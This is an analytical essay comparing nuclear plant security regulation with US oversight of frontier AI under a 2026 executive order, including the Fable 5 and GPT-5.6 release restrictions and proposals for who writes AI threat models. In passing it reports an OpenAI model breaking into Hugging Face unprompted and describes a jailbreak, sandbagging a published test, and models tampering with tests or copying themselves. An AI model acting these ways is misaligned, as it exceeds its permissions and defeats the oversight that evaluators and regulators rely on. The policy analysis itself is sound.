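Edward Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared the new exercises to professional wrestling. The NRC answered that replacing pass-or-fail exercises with training would greatly reduce worries about conflicts of interest, according to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report. That may be true, but only because nobody can fail the new exercises, which also makes them a weak test.

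In June the NRC proposed wider changes in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Plants would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance", though the commissioners had decided in 2016 that the two meant the same thing in practice. The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year.

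The proposal would also make the design basis threat matter more. If a plant could show that the attackers described there could not cause a serious release of radiation, even with no guards to stop them, most of the physical security rules would no longer apply to it. Underestimating the attackers, which at present may leave a plant with too few guards, could then remove its obligation to have any.

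The NRC estimates that the changes would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years, nearly all of it for the industry. The NRC quotes its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was "simply to save reactor owners money".

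The proposal was probably still pending in late October, since FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the NRC was calling a different rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The agency's independent panel of reactor experts is unlikely to provide an outside check on security, because the panel's reviews do not cover threat assessment, physical security or mock attacks, according to a November notice described in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

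### Would the same system work for AI?

The nuclear system depends on three conditions: the hazards of a reactor are known and change slowly, the adversary comes from outside the plant, and a mock attack shows fairly clearly whether the defence works. The table shows how far each holds for the main threats from AI.

| AI threat | Known, stable hazard | Adversary outside | Clear test |
|---|---|---|---|
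| Theft of a model's weights | Mostly | Yes, perhaps with inside help | Mostly |
| Misuse for cyberattacks | No | Yes, but often as a customer | Partly |
| Misuse for biological or chemical weapons | Partly | Yes, but often as a customer | No |
| Harmful behaviour by the model itself | No | No | Only when the model misbehaves |

Engineers can list the equipment an attacker would need to destroy at a reactor, and an inspector can check the list. The NRC once found that a site's list of targets omitted the control room and spent fuel pool, and made the owner correct it. Because reactors change so little, the NRC could also update its threat model slowly. It issued a revision 19 months after September 11 and gave plants another 18 months to comply. Anthropic, by comparison, has been revising its safety policy every month or two.

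An AI model's weights are the closest equivalent to a reactor. They are files in known places, and the ways to reach them, through networks, buildings and staff, change more slowly than the model's abilities. The steps to make a biological weapon are also fairly stable, but the number a model can help with changes. Cyberattacks are harder to capture in a fixed description because new software brings new flaws and almost any organisation can be a target. Nobody can yet write a complete list of what might go wrong with a model's own behaviour.

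The NRC plans for disloyal employees, but it doesn't have to plan for a reactor that could act on their behalf. Its approach therefore suits the theft of weights, where the thief may be an outsider, an employee or both. The exemption for enemies of the United States would need rethinking, however, because a foreign state can steal files without sending soldiers, and states are among the most likely thieves of a powerful model. An AI version of the rule that excused developers from defending against states would leave out the adversaries about whom intelligence agencies have the most to contribute.

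Misuse is different because the attacker may have an ordinary account with the developer, and the damage happens elsewhere. The developer can block requests and close accounts, but it can't guard every water utility that a customer might attack. A state could still describe the attackers, but it would have to give duties to the utilities as well. The description would help much less against a model that causes harm by itself, as when OpenAI's model got into Hugging Face, which better intelligence about foreign hackers would not have prevented.

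Mock attacks work best for theft. A developer can hire a team to try to copy a dummy file and see whether it succeeds. The test's value depends on which attackers the team imitates, and staff may learn to beat the test, like the guards who counted intruders. For cyber misuse, evaluators can see whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but that doesn't show whether a particular gang could use the model to break into a real one. Nobody can safely stage a biological attack, so evaluators have to rely on written questions and laboratory studies of harmless substitutes.

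Tests of a model's own behaviour are the most lopsided, because a broken rule is definite evidence, while a model that behaves well may still act differently with other tools, on a longer task, or when the situation doesn't look like a test.

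## The classified benchmark for AI models in the United States

American AI developers have no equivalent of the design basis threat, which specifies the attackers a nuclear plant must prepare for. Under Executive Order 14409, officials measure a model's cyber abilities with a classified test and compare the result with a classified threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access before releasing it to anyone else.

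### What section 3 of the order requires

Section 3(a) of the White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the benchmark. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among others. CAISI, the government's main unit for testing AI models, is part of NIST, so on paper the officials with the most experience of this work only advise on it.

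The Director of the NSA makes the "determination", but the order is unclear about what that covers. Read literally, the clause has the Director set the threshold. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reads it more broadly, as authority both to set the standard and to rule on each model. The narrower reading would let someone outside the NSA apply the threshold, which would be a small check on the agency.

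The agencies share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer might receive a full account of the tasks its model completed, or only the verdict. The developer may also need staff who can lawfully read the assessment. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a guide by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider what security clearances they will need.

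Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between the two releases, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

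The trusted partners are supposed to help secure critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. With access, a water company could look for its own weaknesses before criminals had the same tool. But the order gives no criteria for choosing partners and doesn't specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree.

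Under section 3(c), officials cannot treat anything in section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence to develop or release a model, but their powers under other laws are unaffected. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement anyway without an existing or new statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a government test for dangerous models is the "scaffolding" that a mandatory system would need.

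A developer can therefore stay out without penalty under the order, although Levi and colleagues expect that it might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to each model, while some industry officials wanted 14. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The final version shortened the review and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies consult, but gave the industry no more control over the threshold. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thinks Sacks won the delay but "lost the war", because the two versions are so alike.

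### What a developer cannot infer from the threshold

Officials can't call a score dangerous without a threat model behind it, so a secret threshold keeps that threat model secret too.

Suppose a developer submits three models in turn and learns that only the third is covered. The third is better than the others at finding software flaws, writing code that exploits them and hiding from defenders. The verdict doesn't show which improvement mattered, so the company doesn't know what to restrict. It would be missing several other things as well:

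| What the verdict leaves out | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Whether the feared attacker is a novice, a gang or a state | To decide whom its safeguards must keep out |
| Which tools officials assume attackers already have | To judge whether a rival's model makes its own less of an added risk |
| Whether officials tested the model with its safeguards on, and with what software and computing | To repeat the test |
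| How far the model was from the threshold | To predict whether the next version will cross it |
| How much harm officials are prepared to tolerate | To know whether another safeguard would change the result |

The agencies may privately tell participating companies some of this. The NSA has a reason to be careful even with participants, because a company could submit many versions of a model and estimate the threshold from the ones that crossed it.

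Whatever the threshold is, it applies only to cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but was poor at hacking, would not be covered. A test of hacking ability also can't show whether a model would attack somebody without instructions, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on that danger, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The advice covers how to prepare for and respond to incidents, and does not change the scope of the June order.

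### Two restricted releases in June 2026

The government restricted models from two companies before the classified test was due. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Three days later it received a directive under export controls, the rules on giving sensitive technology to foreigners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a U.S. official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers.

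Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". From what officials had told it verbally, the company understood that somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

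This was an argument about marginal risk. Withdrawing Fable 5 achieves little if attackers can already get the same help from another company's model. Officials may have assumed a different attacker, or known about a use of the jailbreak that they did not disclose. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had responded recklessly to problems with the release, which is a complaint more about its conduct than about the model. Anthropic gave the more detailed account, but it was also losing customers, and outsiders lacked the government's evidence and standard to check that account.

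The government first allowed Mythos 5 back for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department had acted under export controls, which section 3(c) does not cover, though "approve" is an awkward word for an administration that had just ruled out licensing under its own order.

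Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the company's work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared standard for how serious a jailbreak is. Such a standard could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government apparently disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was.

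On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had shown the model to officials over the previous month and thought it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the government's role in milder terms. It describes a preview "at their request" for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and says this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

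GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a working attack by itself. Officials may have been thinking of a skilled attacker who could do the assembly. OpenAI also acknowledged that test thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI's view and the government's caution are compatible, but without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether they disagreed.

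The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Critics saw the two cases as evidence that the voluntary system had become compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release, called the system a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later argued that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The Center is progressive and strongly critical of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

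The timing supports the critics. OpenAI received its request while a competitor's best models were unavailable to most customers, so refusing would have been a large risk. But no developer is publicly known to have refused, so it is unclear how the government would respond.

### The unpublished framework

Officials had begun restricting public information before either dispute. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Those officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group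 work that CAISI was already doing.

In early August a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not say in that statement whether the classified test was also ready. Policymakers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the testing process but not the framework itself. But the official said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

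Officials briefed companies on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

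Companies that were not at the briefing have to decide whether to join a scheme they can't read, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) warned that officials might be deciding who gets a head start. A company that knows the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a competitor that doesn't may discover late in development that its model needs a review.

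Foreign governments are in a similar position. The framework is supposed to explain who can become a trusted partner, but Axios could not establish whether any allied government would qualify. Politico's sources said the vetting would cover only American developers' top-tier models, not cheaper software. If so, the government could hold back a strong American model while an attacker used a slightly weaker foreign one, and nobody outside the process could find out whether officials had accounted for this.

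The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking on 13 October which models it covered, who could read it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. By then the White House had moved on to other arrangements. Officials met developers on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports nothing from that meeting about the classified test or the framework.

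### Which parts need to be secret?

One argument for secrecy is that developers could train their models for a published test. They have a reason to want a low score, because a covered model may reach customers later. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail or refuse those tasks while leaving similar abilities intact. An honest developer might also include published questions in its training data by accident.

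The other main argument is that the questions would reveal what the government knows. If a task involved breaking into a particular make of pump controller, a foreign intelligence service might conclude that the NSA had found a weakness in it, or knew that somebody else had.

These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but weaker reasons to hide a general description of the threshold. They give almost no reason to hide how long a review can last or who becomes a trusted partner. To justify hiding everything, the government would need to show that publishing the rest would expose the questions.

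Export controls suggest that the US government can publish a threshold while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that it has done this for decades with export thresholds such as encryption key length and computer hardware performance. Companies could work out their obligations without learning the methods.

The comparison is imperfect because an engineer can read the length of a key from a product's design but has to test a model to find out how well it hacks. De Mooy suggests publishing a simple measure to identify models for closer review, perhaps the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and earlier American proposals set it at 10²⁶. She acknowledges that computing is a poor measure of danger. Developers can stay just below the threshold, better algorithms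 achieve more with the same computing, and cheap additional training can give a finished model new abilities. So she would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine, and keep the detailed tests classified.

A description in words might be more useful. OpenAI publishes its definition of "Critical" cyber ability and could explain in general terms why GPT-5.6 fell short. The NSA can also write part of a threat model in general terms without revealing secrets. For example, its October advice with NIST and CISA warns developers to expect AI agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

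De Mooy accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. She proposes judging its process by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions. The public text of the order answers them only in part:

| De Mooy's question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
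| How long can review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, with no rule for when the clock starts or what follows |
| Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria? | The developer and the government choose together, without stated criteria |
| What can a developer do if it thinks a determination is wrong? | No appeal, and no rights that it could enforce in court |
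| What will the public be told, and when? | No duty to publish anything |

Only the question about which models are covered comes close to addressing what the test contains. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether a model will be covered, which may not be possible with any threshold based on ability. OpenAI had full access to its own model in July and still underestimated it. But if the abilities that count were published, developers would at least know what to test for.

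She proposes that a model's release should go ahead when the review period expires unless officials invoke a specific law and explain why. If officials are slow, a dangerous model could be released. But under a voluntary framework the developer is already legally free to release it, so the rule would mainly force the government to give its reasons.

De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations that already have early access to models, and nobody has published how they qualified. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the White House gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. No evidence suggests that anything like this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does,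 which would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests models.

De Mooy argues that a developer that disputes a decision should get a written explanation, with only narrow security redactions, and an appeal to another government authority. Anthropic had neither when it switched off its models in June. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Officials could publish these figures without describing any tests.

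A columnist at Semafor thinks critics are wrong to assume the secrecy conceals a finished method, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compares AI with aviation in the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and technical progress. He argues that private companies hold most knowledge of AI safety, so the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That head start could help with offensive hacking, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

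He may well be right about how little there is. The agencies had only 60 days, and Semafor had reported before the briefing that the framework would probably resemble evaluations already under way. But a test at that stage contains fewer secrets worth protecting, and outside experts could still correct its assumptions before officials relied on them. The government's interest in offensive hacking is a reason to conceal what the NSA learns from a model, but it doesn't explain why a developer can't know which abilities would make the NSA want to see the model.

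## How to divide the writing between developer, state and third party

Developers know their models better than they know their attackers, and a state that writes the threat model may let industry's costs affect how it reads the intelligence. Who should write the threat model therefore depends on the danger. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues proposed a way to choose in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a January 2025 memo for the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School. The memo is about evaluations rather than the threat models behind them, but the two jobs overlap. Evaluators need an account of the danger before they can decide what to test, and the memo treats producing that account as part of developing an evaluation.

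### The Oxford Martin criteria

The memo describes four ways to develop an evaluation. An AI safety institute, meaning a government body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, can do the work itself. It is independent and can use classified material, but the work is expensive and outside experts gain no experience from it. The institute can also hire experts to work alongside its staff, which brings in specialised knowledge but takes coordination. Alternatively, the institute or an AI company can fund third parties, such as universities and non-profits. Several teams can then try different approaches and repeat each other's work, though officials have less control over the quality. Finally, the AI company can develop the evaluation itself, which is cheap and uses its expertise, but the company has an interest in a favourable result.

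Thurnherr and colleagues choose among these candidates in two steps. They first rule out anyone who lacks the necessary skills, clearances, money or access to the model. Then they ask who would work fastest, and who is independent enough given how bad the harm could be. A candidate with a conflict of interest may still be suitable if a public body could tell that the candidate's evaluation didn't work.

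The memo's summary mentions nine criteria, but the memo numbers only eight. They carry over to threat models unevenly:

| Criterion | What it means for an evaluation | Does it carry over to a threat model? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | Virologists may have to write the questions | Yes |
| Secrecy | Some tests need classified data | Yes, and often more strongly, because facts about particular attackers are secret |
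| Urgency | The quickest author may be best if harm could come soon | Yes, since testing depends on the threat model |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Public bodies should do more when companies and third parties have other interests | Yes |
| Access to the AI model | Some tests need more than a customer's access | Only for what the AI adds, unless the AI is itself the threat |
| Cost | Data, experts and computing | Partly, since experts' time is the main expense |
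| Skill with the testing method | Evaluators must know how to get the most out of a model | Very little |
| Ease of verification | Officials may need to confirm that somebody else's test works | Yes, but it is harder |

Another team can often discover that a company's test is badly made by repeating it, but nobody can repeat a judgement that a certain gang lacks a chemist. Officials have to either trust whoever made that judgement or find a reviewer who has seen the same intelligence. But a threat model is easy to divide, because one organisation can describe the attacker while another describes what the AI adds. The criteria therefore don't have to assign each danger to a single organisation.

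### When public bodies do the work themselves

The memo adapts its framework from *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), in which Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American. The regimes covered aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each regime, they asked who developed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

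Public bodies did more of the work themselves when an industry was "critical", meaning that it could badly harm outsiders, its risks were uncertain, its claims were expensive to verify, and the audit involved sensitive information. In aviation, officials are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. A faulty radio does relatively little harm, and there are too many kinds of device for officials to examine them all.

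Public bodies also did more in industries with few companies. Stein and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. They assumed two AI developers with 25% each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875. Nuclear power scored 1,500 and radio equipment 557. An agency could therefore examine every leading AI developer directly, if it had the staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people, though they call their figures rough.

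One study recommends that public bodies take a direct part in AI tests that concern national security, need deep access to a model, or involve sensitive information. Private auditors could handle most other work under public supervision. The evidence for this is limited, because the study recorded who did the work in each industry but did not measure how well they did it.

It is also unclear how critical AI is. Stein and colleagues rated each industry on several factors from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and took the average. Accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while AI could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Policymakers need to know how dangerous AI is to decide who should write the threat model, which is slightly circular because they need the threat model to find that out.

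The study also gives more support to having the state judge threat models than to having it write them alone. In nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies judge audit results, but companies and private auditors help develop the audit. Writing a threat model is more like developing an audit than judging its results.

### Applying the criteria to five threats

Thurnherr and colleagues work through examples only for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The table below extends their criteria, which were written for evaluations, to threat models and to three other threats.

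| Threat | Need for secret information | Where most other evidence is | Who should lead the writing | What others should add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and chemical weapons | High, especially for nuclear | Government laboratories | The state, with cleared contractors | The developer: what its model contributes |
| Biological weapons | Low for amateurs, high for foreign states | Universities and biosecurity groups | Third parties for amateurs; the state for foreign programmes | The developer: test results and records of misuse |
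| Cyberattack | Moderate | Security companies and developers' logs | Several third parties, with developers writing their own versions | The state: corrections about real attackers |
| Theft of model weights | High for the most capable thieves | The developer's networks and staff | The state for the thief; the developer for the routes | Security auditors: weaknesses they find |
| Loss of control | Low | The developer's tests and logs | The developer, following a public body's outline | Third parties with inside access: a separate version |

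The allocation for cyberattacks follows the memo closely. Many people outside government understand hacking, and much of the information is unclassified. The threat models are also uncertain, so it makes sense for several teams to work independently. Thurnherr and colleagues propose funding several third parties and perhaps requiring AI companies to develop some evaluations that others can verify. On these criteria, the case for a secret threat model written only by the government is fairly weak for cyberattacks. Yet the United States chose a classified test and threshold for them in June 2026.

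The state could describe who might steal model weights, much as the NRC does for attackers of nuclear plants, and the developer could work out how such a thief might get in. Stein and colleagues would leave most security audits to private firms, except those whose findings could harm the public if leaked. That exception would probably cover a list of an AI company's weaknesses against foreign spies.

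The answer also affects the threat models for misuse. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest testing some models as if anyone could download the weights, because the weights might leak. If a developer can't rule out theft by a particular state, it should assume in its threat models for weapons and cyberattacks that the state has a copy without safeguards.

### Why biology doesn't belong entirely to the state

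In their memo, Thurnherr and colleagues assign two tests of biological weapons risk to different groups. Government would test whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, because this may require classified information and very deep access to the model. An "uplift study", which measures how much a model helps people with a task, might use only unclassified knowledge. The memo recommends funding several third parties to design these studies, and possibly requiring companies to develop evaluations too.

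Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating the need for security clearances, because much of the work on biological evaluations doesn't require them. For example, a test can measure how well a model explains laboratory methods or helps with a failed experiment. They also found that few people knew how to develop such evaluations, so a rule that admitted only cleared experts would shrink an already small group.

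This argument is less convincing for threat models. A test can show that a model is good at fixing failed experiments, but not that failed experiments stopped a particular group. The group might instead have lacked a pathogen, money or somewhere safe to work. Studies with volunteers can reveal the obstacles for amateurs, but not those for a foreign weapons programme.

Third parties could therefore write the threat models for amateur attackers, while the state writes those for foreign programmes. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction in its two biological thresholds, one for people with basic training and the other for moderately resourced teams with expert backing.

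A university that wrote a threat model under a government contract might be unable to publish the finished version, because American classification rules can cover commissioned work. A foundation could pay for the work instead, but then no official would have a duty to correct the draft.

### Why loss of control is harder

For loss of control, the criteria conflict because the developer has the best access to the evidence but also the strongest interest in a reassuring conclusion. An outsider with only a customer's access is a poor substitute because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, risks such as deception are difficult to assess without examining the inner workings of the particular model.

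They would accept an author with a conflict of interest if somebody else could verify the work. But in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a 2026 commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. If a developer concludes that its model is unlikely to escape its control, a public body can check whether the reasoning makes sense, but it has no standard test to check the conclusion against.

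Developers may also write very little if left to themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 4% for risk modelling, partly because the company used "threat model" to name a whole category of danger and had no structured process for working out how the harm might occur.

A public body could improve on this by writing the questions. It could list ways a model might cause harm by itself, such as tampering with its tests or copying itself to another computer. For each one, the developer would have to explain what would make it possible and what evidence would reveal it. A third party with inside access could then answer the same questions from the same logs, and officials could concentrate on where the two sets of answers differed.

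A common outline might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, but only if somebody had thought to ask about a model attacking another company during a test. It could also make matters worse if developers stopped looking for dangers that weren't on it, so they should also have to add any it leaves out.

### The case for state responsibility

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, proposed making the American government "formally responsible for authoritatively evaluating" two kinds of threat: what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and loss of control.

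A strong argument against relying only on developers is that a hostile state doesn't have to use an American company's model. It could build its own and train it on military records or other data that no company has. A developer that studied only its own models could miss this danger.

Somebody might have to build models designed to do terrible harm in order to understand the danger. Zelikow and colleagues compare some of this work to vaccine research, in which scientists handle the pathogens they want to defeat. Companies are unlikely to profit from the work, and they lack the classified intelligence to do it properly. Officials who did it would also learn to recognize the signs that another country was building such a model.

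The main objection is that governments lack the expertise. Zelikow and colleagues accept this. They saw no prospect that public institutions would match private companies' money, staff and knowledge, and expected companies to do most of the work in partnership with government. An "authoritative" threat evaluation could then be little more than the industry's opinion with government approval.

They reply that an agency doesn't need to repeat every test, as long as it can judge the quality of the companies' work and reach its own conclusions. They would also keep threat evaluators separate from regulators, and leave democratic governments to weigh the risks against the benefits. This would have helped in 2003, when the NRC's staff considered intelligence and the industry's costs together. The separation fits badly with the NSA's several roles under the June 2026 order.

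The argument for having the state write threat models is strongest for threats from foreign states and weakest for loss of control. Intelligence about enemies adds little to a threat model of a company's own AI system, so the main reason for the state to write that one is its independence from the company.

### The case for a stronger federal institute

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal Khan comments on, would give CAISI the leading role. Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it, while the security agencies would supply staff and data about weapons and cyberattacks. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. Developers would still evaluate the risks of their own models, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded.

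This arrangement is attractive because one civilian body would see both the secret intelligence and the test results, and developers would have to answer it in public. That is more open than the classified process under the June order. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in the details. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

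Khan is mainly concerned about who would really write the standards. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on methods for measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, and to use measurements the developers supply. Khan argues that industry therefore "shapes the substance of the benchmark even where it does not hold the pen". CAISI's name on the standards could make this worse, because readers would mistake industry's preferences for the government's judgement.

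But Khan doesn't want to exclude the companies, because they employ most of the people with the relevant expertise. Khan suggests that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them, and keep final authorship. Developers could then contribute what they know, and it would be easier to see what they had changed.

Khan also asks why OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors instead of doing the assessments itself. Private assessors are useful when officials have too much work, but there are only about five frontier developers. This reasoning agrees with what Stein and colleagues found about industries with few companies. Government assessors would also be closer to the classified data. However, they would be expensive, because CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for staff. Khan reports that a draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year.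 The number of models may also grow, so Khan accepts that a mix of public and private assessors could be reasonable.

### The case for private governance bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would leave most of the writing to private organisations. A government commission would license several of them to write safety standards, develop evaluations and audit developers each year, for which they would presumably need threat models. Developers could choose whether to join and which organisation to use. In return, a certified developer would generally be protected from lawsuits by people harmed through a customer's misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

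Ball argues that regulation is a valuable service, and a monopoly is rarely the best way to provide one. A single regulator would give every profession that feared competition from AI one place to lobby. Congress might also fail to fund it properly, as Ball thinks has happened with the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Companies may be more willing to share commercial secrets with a neutral private organisation than with a regulator that could use them in a case against the company.

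Competition could also improve the threat models. One organisation might specialise in AI models that anyone can download, and another in biology. If two organisations described the same attacker differently, outsiders would at least know that the question was unsettled.

But developers could choose the organisation that assumed the least dangerous attackers. Ball would let the commission revoke an organisation's licence, which would remove legal protection from all its clients. If one company caused a disaster under lax supervision, the organisation's other clients would lose their protection too, so developers have a reason to avoid lax organisations.

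This would probably deter obvious negligence. It is less useful when nobody notices a mistake in the threat model until the attack. To notice such mistakes earlier, the commission would need its own view of the attackers, and the state would be back to writing threat models. If most developers had chosen the same organisation, the commission might also hesitate to expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits.

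Private organisations would also have trouble handling classified material. Thurnherr and colleagues say that some people in private industry can get clearances, but that large-scale classified work is difficult there and, in some areas, impossible with the most sensitive material. Ball doesn't expect private organisations to do everything, since his list of safeguards includes giving models to the government for national security tests before release.

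His system would work best for dangers that experts can study without secret information, such as amateur biology and ordinary cybercrime. Developers would have less reason to accept the bargain for loss-of-control risks, because the legal protection covers only misuse by customers. If a model escaped from a company's own systems and caused harm, people could still sue the company.

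## Which bodies supply classified intelligence

A threat model for a foreign weapons programme or a state-backed thief needs facts that only governments hold. No single agency has them all, and most of the relevant agencies existed long before AI developers did.

### Four types of secret

Four types of secrets could improve a threat model: what adversaries intend, what they can do and how, technical facts about weapons, and defenders' weaknesses.

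| Type of secret | Example | Main holders in the United States | Main holders in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' intentions | A gang's plan to extort money from a water company | CIA and NSA abroad; FBI at home | MI6 and GCHQ abroad; MI5 at home |
| Their abilities and methods | The tools the gang uses, and the step at which it keeps failing | NSA and FBI | GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
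| Technical facts about weapons | Which stage of making a weapon is hardest | Energy Department laboratories for nuclear weapons; defence and homeland security laboratories for chemical and biological ones | Atomic Weapons Establishment; Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
| The defender's weaknesses | A flaw in a common make of pump controller | NSA and CISA | NCSC; MI5's protective security branch |

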